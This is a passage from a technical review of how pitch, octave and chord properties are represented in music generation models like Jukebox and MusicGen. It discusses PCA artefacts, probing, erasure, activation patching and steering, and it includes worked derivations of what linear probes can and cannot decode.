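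Neighbouring notes on an instrument usually sound alike. On a logarithmic frequency scale, raising a note by a semitone moves all its overtones by the same distance, so one note's spectrum is roughly a shifted copy of the next.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the extreme case of a path whose every step goes in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, position *t* on a path of *n* steps has a value on component *k* proportional to

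cos(πkt/n),

and that component explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first five components explain about 61%, 15%, 7%, 4% and 2%. Over 36 notes they complete 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 cycles. One turn per octave needs three cycles, which would be the sixth component, and Yagi and colleagues kept only five.

A random walk also lacks the two waves that form a circle, which have the same frequency and are a quarter of a cycle apart. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) reports that each component of such an artefact has its own frequency, and that lower frequencies explain more variance. Smoothness alone is therefore a poor explanation for the Hammond organ, whose notes lie very close to a regular helix. It is a more serious concern for instruments with low scores, because the first component of a random walk is nearly a straight line in pitch, which already gives a score of about 0.5. The fit could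 raise this slightly by partly following the wave of 2.5 cycles.

Running the full procedure on random walks of 36 steps in 4,800 dimensions would show how high a path can score just by being smooth. A further test would be to extend the range of notes from three octaves to six. The period of an artefact is 2n/k, so it would double in semitones, whereas the period of a real octave pattern would stay at 12. Wei and colleagues' notes cover nine octaves, so the clips for this test already exist.

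### Overtones that notes an octave apart share

Yagi and colleagues also built artificial tones to find out which parts of a sound produce the helix. Each tone combined a fundamental frequency with a chosen set of harmonics, which are whole-number multiples of it. Some tones also contained components at a half, a third or a quarter of the fundamental. Of the 137 combinations, some had equally loud components and others had components that weakened with distance from the fundamental.

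On Jukebox, the highest Helicality score was 7.744, for tones containing ½, 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the fundamental. Pure tones scored 0.619, and tones containing 1, 7 and 8 times the fundamental scored lowest, at 0.583. In a regression across all the tones, components at 2, 4, 8, ½ and ¼ times the fundamental generally raised Helicality, while those at 3, 5, 6, 7 and ⅓ generally lowered it. The rankings on the two models had a correlation of 0.78.

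Yagi and colleagues related this result to octave equivalence in human hearing, but a simpler explanation is that notes an octave apart share overtones. The overlap is especially large in these tones. A tone with components at 220, 440, 880 and 1,760 Hz shares three of its four frequencies with the same kind of tone an octave higher, and none with the tones in between.

A short calculation shows what this overlap does to the principal components. Suppose the similarity *s* between two activations depends only on the distance *d* between the notes in semitones. For a long row of notes, the components then approach pure waves, for the same mathematical reason as in the random walk, and the variance of a wave with a period of *P* semitones is

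s(0) + 2 Σ_d s(d) cos(360° d/P).

If notes an octave apart are more alike, s(12) increases. This equally strengthens the waves with periods of 12 and 6 semitones, which make one and two turns per octave, because cos 360° and cos 720° are both 1. A note's third harmonic coincides with the fundamental of the note 19 semitones higher, so these two notes also resemble each other. For a period of 12, the cosine at 19 semitones is −0.87, so this resemblance weakens the one-turn wave.

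| Harmonic | Distance to the note whose fundamental it matches | Effect on one turn per octave | Effect on two turns per octave | Usual effect on Helicality in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 semitones | +1 | +1 | Raises it |
| 3 | 19 | −0.87 | +0.50 | Lowers it |
| 4 | 24 | +1 | +1 | Raises it |
| 5 | about 28 | −0.50 | −0.50 | Lowers it |
| 6 | 31 | −0.87 | +0.50 | Lowers it |

The calculated effects on one turn per octave have the same signs as the experimental results, although the calculation doesn't involve Jukebox. The calculation also suggests why tones with only 1, 7 and 8 times the fundamental score so low. The eighth harmonic is 36 semitones above the fundamental, but the highest and lowest notes in the experiment are only 35 semitones apart, and the seventh harmonic falls between two notes of the scale. None of these tones shares a frequency with the tone an octave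 above it.

The calculation assumes that activations keep the similarities found in the spectrum, though the codec and the transformer could change them. But a helix can arise from spectra without a neural network. In *Learning the Helix Topology of Musical Pitch*, Lostanlen, Sridhar and colleagues (2019) measured how strongly the loudness of 72 frequency bands correlated across 1,212 recordings of single notes. They then placed strongly correlated bands close together in three dimensions, without specifying which bands were an octave apart. The bands formed a helix with one turn per octave.

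The shape depended on the instruments. Trumpet notes, which have loud high overtones, gave a helix, while harp notes, which have little energy at twice the fundamental, gave a nearly straight line. The shape also depended on settings such as how many neighbours each band was linked to and whether loudness was on a logarithmic scale. Each point in this study was a frequency band, whereas each point in Yagi and colleagues' was a note, so the results can't be compared directly. A direct comparison would apply the same components and fit to the spectra of the 36 notes and to the codec's output for them. If those inputs scored as high as Jukebox's activations, the helix would not be evidence that the transformer had learned anything about octaves.

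Two pure tones an octave apart share no frequencies, but a model that represented pitch class independently of overtones should still give them the same angle. Jukebox's score for pure tones was lower than for any of the 92 instruments. This favours the explanation based on overtones, although pure tones are rare in recorded music and Jukebox may simply process them poorly.

### Where the helix arises

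Yagi and colleagues left open whether the helix originates in the transformer or in earlier representations. The results by layer suggest that both contribute. In Jukebox, Helicality averaged over instruments rises with depth and peaks in the later layers. It peaks at layer 52 for the Hammond organ and between layers 50 and 56 for the five best artificial tones. If the transformer only passed on what it received from the codec, the score should not rise with depth.

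Some tones also produce a smaller peak in the first half of Jukebox, and this peak depends closely on their overtones. 八木 and colleagues examined the 30 artificial tones that scored at least 2. The early peak appeared in all eight tones that contained the second and fourth harmonics and nothing outside the octave series, in only one of the other nine tones limited to that series, and in none of the 13 with other harmonics. Similarity in the input seems to shape the early layers directly, and the later layers then make the helix clearer, perhaps by strengthening the octave pattern or by removing unrelated variation around it. Helicality can't distinguish between these two explanations.

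Running the notes through a transformer with random weights behind the trained codec would show how much of the helix depends on training. 佐藤, 田中 and colleagues designed a more gradual version of this comparison in *音楽基盤モデルの表現形成における学習過程の解析手法の検討*. For both MusicGen and Jukebox, they construct a continuous path from untrained weights to the trained ones and measure Helicality at points along it to find how close to the trained weights the helix appears.

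The helices may also differ between instruments, because the components were computed separately for each one. A piano's C and a flute's C could each lie on a clear helix, but the two helices could run in unrelated directions. A pitch-class probe that works on unseen instruments needs directions that the instruments share. A stricter test would therefore find the plane of the circle using some instruments, then measure the angles of other instruments' notes in that plane.

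Yagi and colleagues didn't alter the helix during generation, so it remains unknown whether Jukebox or MusicGen uses it. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports such a test for the number helix, in which removing the helix's dimensions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole layer's contribution.

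## How to test whether decodable information is used

A probe takes no part in generation, so even perfect accuracy leaves open whether later layers use the same information.

Information can remain in the activations because it was in the input. Each transformer layer adds to the residual stream, so whatever enters the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. A probe might detect the echo of the recording room even if no part of the model uses it. A probe may also succeed by detecting a correlated property that the model does use, as a probe for key might do with note counts. A layer may also still carry the mode of a piece after the last computation that depends on it.

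### Properties that could not help the model

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained text classifiers on a task where a chosen property was no help. The models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. From 392,702 sentence pairs, Ravichander and colleagues selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varies in this set, it cannot help a model choose an answer. They trained one model on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of all the pairs, then probed both for tense. They repeated the experiment with pairs that had only singular subjects, and again with pairs that had only singular objects.

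The table gives the probe accuracies for one of their architectures, a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence. Guessing scores 50%.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training | Varied, no pretrained word vectors | Constant, no pretrained word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
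| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Making a property useless hardly changed how well the probes could decode it. Much of the accuracy came from the word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text, but the useless properties remained decodable without them. The probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so these results don't show that a linear probe could decode the information.

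In a simpler experiment, the model predicted whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Shrinking the model's vectors lowered the probe's accuracy and left task accuracy the same, which suggests that models keep irrelevant information when their vectors are large enough to hold it.

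A music generator has to predict everything that sounds next, so more properties are useful to it than to these classifiers. The greater risk with a generator is naming the wrong property, such as reporting that it uses the key when it uses note counts.

Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes some early work in which researchers assumed that linear probes find the features a model uses, and that more complex probes may find features it doesn't use. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) gave this view some support. They used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations, and the model became better at matching verbs to their subjects. Other researchers removed decodable properties and found that performance did not always suffer. Belinkov concluded that probes can show how easily a property can be extracted relative to others, but that researchers need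 to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses the property.

### Erasure

Erasure removes the directions from which a probe can decode a property and measures how much the model's output suffers. The older method is iterative nullspace projection. The researcher fits a linear probe with two classes, scales its weights *w* to length 1, and replaces every activation by

h′ = h − (w · h) w.

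The new activations have no component along *w*, so this probe now predicts the same class for every clip. Another probe might still succeed using a different direction. The researcher fits a new probe to the changed activations, removes its direction as well, and repeats this until new probes do no better than the majority-class baseline.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this method to the last layer of BERT and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94% of the time because this version of the test left the word visible in the input. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

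| Property | Majority baseline | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
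| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A linear probe could find the start and end of phrases in BERT's representations, but erasing this information did not harm word prediction. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure. With only six properties, even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been statistically significant, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence than the correlation. However, that result shows only that the last step of BERT's computation does not need phrase boundaries. Erasing the start of phrases at layer 5 or 7 slightly reduced word accuracy when the word was hidden.

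The first row is weak evidence about grammatical relations, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors does almost as much damage as removing the chosen ones.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a formula that removes far fewer directions. It relies on a proof that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant answer, for the usual convex losses, exactly when every class has the same average activation. For two classes, such as major and minor, let μ be the overall average, δ the difference between the two class averages, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The formula then becomes

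h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ.

This moves both class averages to μ while changing the activations as little as possible on average. In a repeat of the BERT experiment with 18 parts of speech, this method removed 17 dimensions and the iterative method removed 360. Erasure had its largest effect at layer 6 with the iterative method and at layer 11 with this one, so the choice of erasure method can change where a model appears to use a property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that random removal did more damage than the iterative method in two of three cases, so those cases give no evidence that the model uses the property. Random removal did not do more damage than LEACE or mean projection, a simpler method based on the class averages.

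Even the smallest possible erasure also changes properties that correlate with the erased one. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, the first marking whether the instrument is a violin and the second whether the note is high. Half the clips are of violins, and 80% of the violin notes are high, compared with 20% of the notes from other instruments.

| Clip | Share of clips | Activation before | After erasing "violin" |
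|---|---|---|---|
| Violin, high | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.7) |
| Violin, low | 10% | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.3) |
| Other instrument, high | 10% | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.3) |
| Other instrument, low | 40% | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.3) |

Both groups now average (0.5, 0.5), so erasure has succeeded. But the second number has changed too, so a layer that uses only register now gets the wrong values, and the output could change even if the model never uses the violin marker. If every instrument played high and low notes equally often, δ would be (1, 0) and erasure would leave register unchanged, so the crossed design of Wei and colleagues' synthetic clips is useful here too.

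Elazar and colleagues also checked whether erasure had removed more than the intended property. They gave the true labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the final step. Word accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so in the second case the erasure had removed other information too.

Removing random directions is a weak control for damage, because they usually carry little of the variation in the activations. When *LEACE* erased parts of speech at every layer of the language model Pythia 6.9B, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte, while random removal raised it only to 0.66. Predicting from word frequencies alone would give a loss of 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should not do worse than that, so part of the increase probably comes from general damage to the model.

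If erasing a property harms the model's performance, that is evidence that later layers depend on the property or on something correlated with it. If erasure has no effect, the model may still use the property in a non-linear form or recompute it from other information. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech at any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Erasing mode from a whole collection might also leave it decodable among the pieces centred on A, if the model represents mode differently for each tonal centre. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasing a property overall from erasing it within each group.

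### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input, rather than removing part of it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. The researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores an activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the original. If the model now answers "Paris", the activation matters for recalling the location.

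For a music model, one input could be a piano playing A, C♯ and E, and the other the same piano playing A, C and E. The patch at layer ℓ is

h_ℓ(minor clip) ← h_ℓ(major clip).

The clips should match in everything except chord quality, because the patch transfers every difference between them. If only the major chord were played on an organ, the organ might cause a change in the output. Silberschein and colleagues met this requirement in Aria with pairs of chorale openings that differ in a single note.

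If the continuation changes as expected, the activation at that layer and position contains a difference that affects the rest of the model's computation. This doesn't establish that the model uses the direction the probe found, since the patch replaced the whole vector. If the continuation doesn't change, the information may have reached the output another way. Later layers can get it from earlier positions that still contain the original chord, and other components sometimes compensate when one is altered.

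Patching at the last position is informative only in the layers where its effect rises. A transformer computes next-token probabilities from the last position's vector after the final layer, so replacing that vector gives exactly the other input's probabilities, whatever property is being tested. Before the first layer, the patch has no effect if both inputs end with the same token. The effect therefore has to rise from nothing to complete somewhere in the network. Silberschein and colleagues patched the last position in Aria and saw the effect begin to grow around layer 6. That starting point is more informative about the model than the strong effect in the late layers.

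### Patching a single direction

To test a probe's direction specifically, one can replace only the component along it. For a direction *v* of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v.

Makelov and colleagues warned that this kind of patching can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. Their example is a tiny network that copies a number *x*. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first number, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output therefore depends on *x* only through the third number. The table shows the result of patching from x = 5 into x = 1.

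| What the patch replaces | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The first and second numbers, completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The third row looks like a success, although neither of the numbers it changes normally affects the output. The first differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. Intervening along a direction that combines the two makes the second number nonzero because the first differs between the inputs. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2, where it seemed to encode the position of a name in a sentence.

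Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion" and regarded such effects as genuine facts about how networks represent information. They also criticised the test for detecting them, which patches only the part of a direction that the next weights transmit and checks whether most of the effect remains. In the tiny network, the third number keeps only 20% of its effect, even though it carries the signal. The misleading direction keeps 40%, so the test fails to single it out. Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. Patches in its MLP layers (the parts that process each position separately) produced the intended name at most 4.2% of the time, while GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the original task.

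The objection to the test is convincing, but the tiny network still shows that a successful patch does not prove that the model uses the information. Checking whether the patched activation could occur naturally is not enough either, because no input produces (3, 2, 1) or (1, 0, 5). The last row of the table suggests a better comparison. If replacing a whole component has no effect but replacing one direction within it does, the model probably doesn't use that direction on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to this problem, and most music probes read activations there.

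### Steering

Steering adds a vector during generation,

h′ = h + αv,

at chosen layers and positions. The direction *v* often comes from a probe, for example the weights for minor minus the weights for major, and α sets the strength. Most published interventions on chords and instruments in music generators work this way, partly because steering also gives users a way to control the music.

If steering towards minor produces minor music, something in the model responds to the steering direction, but the model may not use that direction without steering. In the tiny network, adding α to the second number changes the output by 2α, even though that number is otherwise zero for every input.

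A large α makes this more likely because it can push the activations outside the range that real music produces. Aria's activations have 1,536 numbers, so the typical component along a random direction is 1/√1536, or about 2.6%, of an activation's length. Silberschein and colleagues added vectors of 10% to 25% of the average activation length, which is four to ten times as much. Activations may vary more along a probe's direction than along a random one, so these vectors may be less extreme than this comparison suggests. Comparing α with the standard deviation of v · h over real pieces would show how extreme each intervention is.

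Silberschein and colleagues tried a range of strengths α and reported the one with the strongest harmonic effect. This can inflate the result, as picking the best layer can. Choosing α on one set of prompts and testing on another avoids the problem, and random vectors of the same length should go through the same search. It also helps to check that the effect grows gradually with α and reverses when α is negative.

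Steering can fail even if the model uses the property, because the direction may be wrong. Suppose one number in the activation is a chord signal plus noise and another is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), but the chord changes only the first number. Adding (1, −1) to the activation would also change the second number, which could disturb whatever the model uses it for. The difference between the average activations for the two chord classes would give the correct direction, (1, 0), if the noise is the same on average in both. No single direction would work for a property whose representation depends on another property, as a scale's may depend on its root.

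### Measuring the effect in the music

Researchers can often measure the effect of an intervention on a language model by the change in the probability of one word, such as "Paris". In an audio generator, a codec token covers a few milliseconds of sound and doesn't correspond to a note or an instrument, so they have to generate several seconds of music and check what it contains. Because generation is random, each prompt needs several continuations with and without the intervention.

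It's tempting to score these continuations with the probe that supplied the steering direction, but this is circular. If v = w/‖w‖, the probe's score at the steered layer becomes

w · (h + αv) + b = (w · h + b) + α‖w‖.

Adding a vector of length α along a probe's weight vector w raises the probe's score by α‖w‖, even if no later layer uses that direction and the audio doesn't change. The residual stream also carries the added vector forward, so probes at later layers may respond to it too. Running the finished audio through the unaltered model removes the added vector, but the probe can still make mistakes. If a violin probe responds to any bright, high sound, steering may produce bright, high sounds that the probe then classifies as violins.

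*Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* shows how results can differ when steering is also measured independently of the probes. Linear probes on Stable Audio Open supplied the steering directions, and the same probes detected steadily more of the target instruments, vocals and genres as steering strength increased. Measurements with a separate audio-language model, which relates sound to text, confirmed that steering could suppress these properties. They gave weaker evidence that it could add them, suggesting only that moderate steering worked in some settings. Stronger steering could degrade the music.

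For models that generate notes, a program can name the chords directly from the output, as Silberschein and colleagues did for Aria. For audio, transcription software can first turn the sound into notes, though it may make more errors on distorted audio. Chroma is simpler to use than transcription. When Zhao and colleagues steered MusicGen towards single pitch classes, the success rate measured with chroma was lower than the rate measured with their probe.

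Instruments are harder to score by rule, so a separate classifier is more practical. It should be trained on different data from the probe and take a spectrogram as input instead of the generator's activations. Its accuracy should be measured on unsteered generated clips, because a classifier trained on studio recordings may fail on generated sound. Listeners can judge the same clips in random order without knowing which were steered. Most listeners can recognise a violin, but they need training to tell a diminished chord from a minor one.

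The properties that steering should leave unchanged also need measuring. If steering towards minor also lowers the register and slows the tempo, the direction combines several properties, and the change to minor may be a side effect of one of the others. Silberschein and colleagues checked the range and length of the generated notes and used the Fréchet Music Distance, a statistical comparison between sets of pieces, to measure how far the steered music had moved from real chorales.

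## Chord root and chord quality in MusicGen

A chord's root and quality depend on the same three notes, but one can be much easier than the other to decode with a linear probe. This difference follows from how triads are built and would appear even in a layer that only encoded which notes were present, so it has to be worked out before interpreting probe results on MusicGen.

### What a list of notes allows

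Suppose a layer records only which pitch classes sound. Its activation for a chord is then a vector of twelve numbers, with a 1 for each pitch class in the chord and a 0 for the rest. C major has ones at C, E and G, and C minor has them at C, E♭ and G.

A probe can easily read the root from this vector. Suppose that, for each candidate root, the probe gives weight 1 to the root and the fifth (seven semitones above the root), and 0.5 to the minor and major thirds (three and four semitones above). C major then scores 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 for the root C, and the next-highest scores are 1.5, for E and A. C minor also scores 2.5 for C, with E♭ and A♭ next at 1.5. The same holds in every transposition, so the probe finds the root of all 24 major and minor triads. It can also find the root of diminished triads if the note six semitones above the root gets a weight of 0.5. No probe can find the root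 of an augmented triad from pitch classes alone, because C, E and G♯ are also the notes of the augmented triads on E and G♯.

Quality is harder to read, for the same reason as scale type. A single set of weights has to work for every root. Each pitch class belongs to three major triads and three minor ones. C, for example, is in C, F and A♭ major and in C, F and A minor. Adding up the probe's scores over all twelve roots therefore gives the same total for both qualities:

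Σ (w · x_major + b) = 3(w_C + w_C♯ + … + w_B) + 12b = Σ (w · x_minor + b).

If the probe were always right, every major triad would score above zero and every minor triad below it, so the two classes could not have equal total scores. Because their totals are equal, no linear classifier can separate them.

The two classes also have the same average vector, with 0.25 in every position. The proof behind *LEACE* implies that a linear probe fitted to a balanced set with the usual losses therefore cannot improve on giving each class a probability of one half. Weights chosen for accuracy instead of loss can do better, but they still misclassify some triads. Scoring C major above C minor requires more weight on E than on E♭, and scoring G major above G minor requires more weight on B than on B♭. With those weights, E minor (E, G, B) scores higher than E♭ major (E♭, G, B♭), so at least one of these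 six chords is misclassified. This group has twelve transpositions and each triad is in three of them, so at least four of the 24 triads are misclassified, and accuracy cannot exceed 83%.

Knowing the octave does not resolve this conflict, because all six chords can be played around the same G, and the argument then applies to individual piano keys as well as to pitch classes. Overtones don't resolve it either if the layer only adds them up, because every note has the same pattern of overtones, shifted to its own pitch.

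Even detecting pairs of notes is insufficient. C and E sound together in C major and A minor, C and E♭ in A♭ major and C minor, and C and G in C major and C minor. Each such pair belongs to exactly one major and one minor triad, so the totals stay equal if the vector also has a number for every pair. What does work is a unit that responds only to three notes together, such as

max(0, x_C + x_E + x_G − 2),

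which is 1 for C major and 0 for the other 23 triads. Twelve of these units, one per root, identify every major triad. An MLP probe with twelve hidden units could therefore compute the quality from a list of notes, and the MLP that Wei and colleagues used had 512.

### Probes with one class per chord

Many chord probes predict root and quality together, which changes what a linear probe can do. *PHALAR* (2026) uses guitar recordings to fit a linear probe to a learned audio representation. The probe has 25 classes: twelve major chords, twelve minor chords and no chord. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026) describes a linear probe with the same classes.

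| Label | Linear probe on the twelve-number vector, major and minor triads |
|---|---|
| Root, 12 classes | 100% possible |
| Quality, 2 classes | 50% if fitted with the usual losses, at most 83% with any weights |
| Root and quality together, 24 classes | 100% possible |

In the last row, each class gives weight 1 to its own three notes. A C major chord then scores 3 for the class "C major" and at most 2 for any other. The winning class also gives the quality, but choosing the highest of 24 scores is a non-linear step. A linear probe can tell C major from C minor this way using only the notes, so its success would not show that the model represents "major" as something C major and D major share. The comparison in *PHALAR* with the same probe on chroma features is therefore useful, because chroma is close to a plain list of pitch classes.

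### Two studies of MusicGen's chords

Gus Xia and colleagues published two workshop papers in 2024 on the difference between root and quality. In *Exploring the Internal Mechanisms of Music LLMs*, Ma and Xia (2024) gave MusicGen single chords and found that its representations of some concepts, including chord quality, were not easily linearly separable. When they added vectors for other musical concepts to the residual stream, the probes performed substantially better. Changing only one attention head in every layer was enough for a significant gain. According to Kanatas and colleagues, the added vectors were for the chord's root and third, and the gains suggest that MusicGen encodes chord quality in a form that is not readily accessible.

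That reading depends on how the added vectors relate to the clips. If every clip receives the same vector, adding it can't improve a linear probe at the same layer, because it shifts each class's score by the same amount for every clip. Any gain must come from later layers, which process the shifted activations non-linearly. Such a gain would reflect MusicGen's computation, but under conditions that don't occur in normal use.

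If each clip instead receives the vectors for its own root and third, the intervention itself adds information about chord quality, since a C root with an E third, for example, occurs only in a major or augmented chord. A linear probe at the layer where the vectors are added still couldn't detect the quality if that layer held only a list of notes, because the added vectors, summed over all twelve roots, are the same for major and minor chords. But a later MLP layer could combine the root and the third, and a probe after it would then detect a property that the original activations may have lacked. Adding vectors for a wrong root or third, or adding the correct vectors to a transformer with random weights, would help to show whether the quality was already in the activations or came from the intervention.

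Ma and Xia concluded that their findings point to differences between human and machine perception of music. The difficulty of decoding chord quality is weak support for this, because any representation that lists notes without relating them to a root poses the same difficulty, including a piano roll that a musician could read at sight.

Ma, Li and Xia (2024), in *Do Music LLMs Learn Symbolic Concepts?*, compared MusicGen with MERT, a masked model trained only for analysis. They probed and manipulated the models' hidden states to test whether the models learn concepts such as pitch and chord or rely on shallow patterns in the context. Both models represented pitch and chord root, more strongly in deeper layers, and retained pitch much better than timbre and root better than chord quality. Kanatas and colleagues, summarizing the study, describe pitch and root as content and timbre and quality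 as style, and say that content becomes more consistently recoverable with depth.

The improvement with depth agrees with what Kanatas and colleagues later found for MusicGen. It fits less well with their result for masked models, where key, chords and pitch were easiest to decode about 30% of the way through the network. That figure is an average over five models, including two versions of MERT, so MERT itself may follow a different pattern. One reason to expect this is that MERT was trained to predict both codec tokens and a spectrum whose frequency bands are spaced like musical notes, which could keep pitch accessible near the output.

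Grouping pitch with chord root as content, and timbre with chord quality as style, combines two different comparisons. The derivation predicts that root will be easier to decode than quality from any layer that encodes the notes linearly, whether or not the model favors content. It does not apply to pitch and timbre, since a linear probe can read a marker for "violin" regardless of the pitch. If timbre fades with depth, the cause must lie in the model or its training. The parallel between the two pairs is therefore weaker evidence for a general preference for content than it first appears.

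### Reconciling the probe scores

On synthetic chords of four qualities, an MLP probe on the large MusicGen reached 0.989. The derivation shows that this result can be consistent with Ma and Xia, despite the apparent contradiction, because an MLP can compute quality from activations that represent only the individual notes. The derivation doesn't show that the MLP did so. MusicGen might encode quality in some other non-linear form, or even in a linear one that the MLP also uses.

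Zhao and colleagues' score of 0.834, from a linear probe on the same chords, is more informative. With four qualities, the class averages of the twelve-number vectors are again identical, so a linear probe fitted with the usual losses would get about 25% from the pitch classes. The averaged activations must therefore contain something more, but the score doesn't show that they distinguish major from minor well. A layer that detects pairs of notes would be enough to identify the other two qualities, because only diminished triads contain two notes six semitones apart and only augmented triads consist entirely of major thirds. A linear probe that got all of those right and guessed between major and minor would score 75%. To reach 83.4%, it would need to be right on only 67% of the major and minor chords. Separate scores for the four qualities would show whether 0.834 conflicts with "hard to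 separate linearly".

This extra information might not have come from training. Some of the 2,048 numbers in an untrained transformer would also depend on combinations of three notes, and a linear probe could use them to memorise the 144 chords one by one.

Testing on a root that was absent from training gives a clearer result here than it does for most properties. Suppose the probe assigns each chord to the class with the closer average, and the training data leave out both chords on C. Among the eleven remaining major triads, E♭ occurs three times and E only twice. Among the minor triads, these counts are reversed. The probe therefore associates E♭ with major and E with minor, and it misclassifies both chords on C. A layer that listed only the pitch classes would thus score 0% on unseen roots, while guessing would score 50%. A score near 100% would show that the layer represents quality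 in the same way for different roots.

### How Zhao and colleagues found steering directions

Zhao and colleagues took their steering directions from recursive feature machines. For every target, such as the pitch class C♯ or the quality minor, they trained a separate one at each of the 48 layers to distinguish clips with the target from clips without it. The probe makes its prediction by comparing a new clip with the training clips and adding up the similarities with fitted weights. Because its output *f* is not linear, the direction in which *f* increases fastest differs from clip to clip. Write *g_i* for this direction, the gradient of *f*, at clip *i*. The method collects the gradients of all *n* clips in one matrix,

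M = (1/n) Σ_i g_i g_iᵀ,

and takes its eigenvector *q* with the largest eigenvalue. For any vector *q* of length 1, qᵀMq is the average of (q · g_i)², so this eigenvector is the direction along which the probe's output is most sensitive overall. If *f* were linear with weights *w*, every gradient would equal *w*, and *q* would be the ordinary probe direction w/‖w‖.

For a pitch class this should work well. Whatever else is playing, moving the activation towards "C♯ sounds" raises the probe's predicted probability of C♯, so the gradients point in similar directions. Chord quality is different. In the twelve-number vectors, changing C minor to C major means raising E and lowering E♭, but changing D minor to D major means raising F♯ and lowering F. If a probe's gradient for each root consisted of exactly these two changes, M averaged over the twelve roots would have 1/6 on its diagonal, −1/12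 for each pair of neighbouring semitones, and 0 elsewhere. Its leading eigenvector would alternate in sign around the octave, positive for C, D, E, F♯, G♯ and A♯ and negative for the other six pitch classes.

Adding this vector favours E over E♭, which makes chords with root C major, but it also favours E over F, which makes chords with root C♯ minor. Six roots move towards major and six towards minor, because multiplying each gradient by itself discards its sign. MusicGen's activations contain more than pitch classes, so its steering directions need not be this poor. But the calculation shows how a nearly perfect probe can still give a direction with no consistent effect.

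Zhao and colleagues added η times *q* to the residual stream at a random 30% of generation steps, with more weight on layers where the probe had performed well. The strength η ranged from 0.15 to 0.60, and they generated 250 clips for each target class.

### Notes respond to steering much more than chord quality

The table compares the results for pitch classes with those for chord quality and intervals. The audio scores for pitch classes are again based on chroma. For chord quality, a clip counted as correct if a chord-recognition program output the target quality more often than any other.

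| Target | Scored with | Guessing | Text prompt only | Weakest steering | Strongest steering | Strongest steering and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch class | Probe | 8.3% | 43.6% | 23.1% | 82.4% | 95.2% |
| Pitch class | Audio | 8.3% | 36.0% | 18.5% | 66.5% | 85.1% |
| Chord quality | Probe | 25.0% | 26.7% | 27.1% | 34.4% | 34.7% |
| Chord quality | Audio | 25.0% | 26.4% | 24.4% | 35.0% | 33.6% |
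| Interval | Probe | 8.3% | 10.4% | 12.1% | 22.3% | 24.5% |

Strong steering has a larger effect on notes than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports an increase from 0.23 to 0.82, but 0.23 is the score with weak steering. Without steering or a hint in the prompt, the expected score is 1/12, or about 0.083, because each clip matches exactly one pitch class when the same clips are compared with all twelve in turn.

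The strongest steering produces the target chord quality about 10 percentage points more often than guessing would. With 1,000 clips the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be chance, but most clips still miss the target. The non-linear probe's high decoding accuracy did not lead to reliable control of chord quality, scales or intervals, which are all relations between notes. A fixed vector can make C♯ more likely, but it cannot easily produce a third that changes with the root of each chord.

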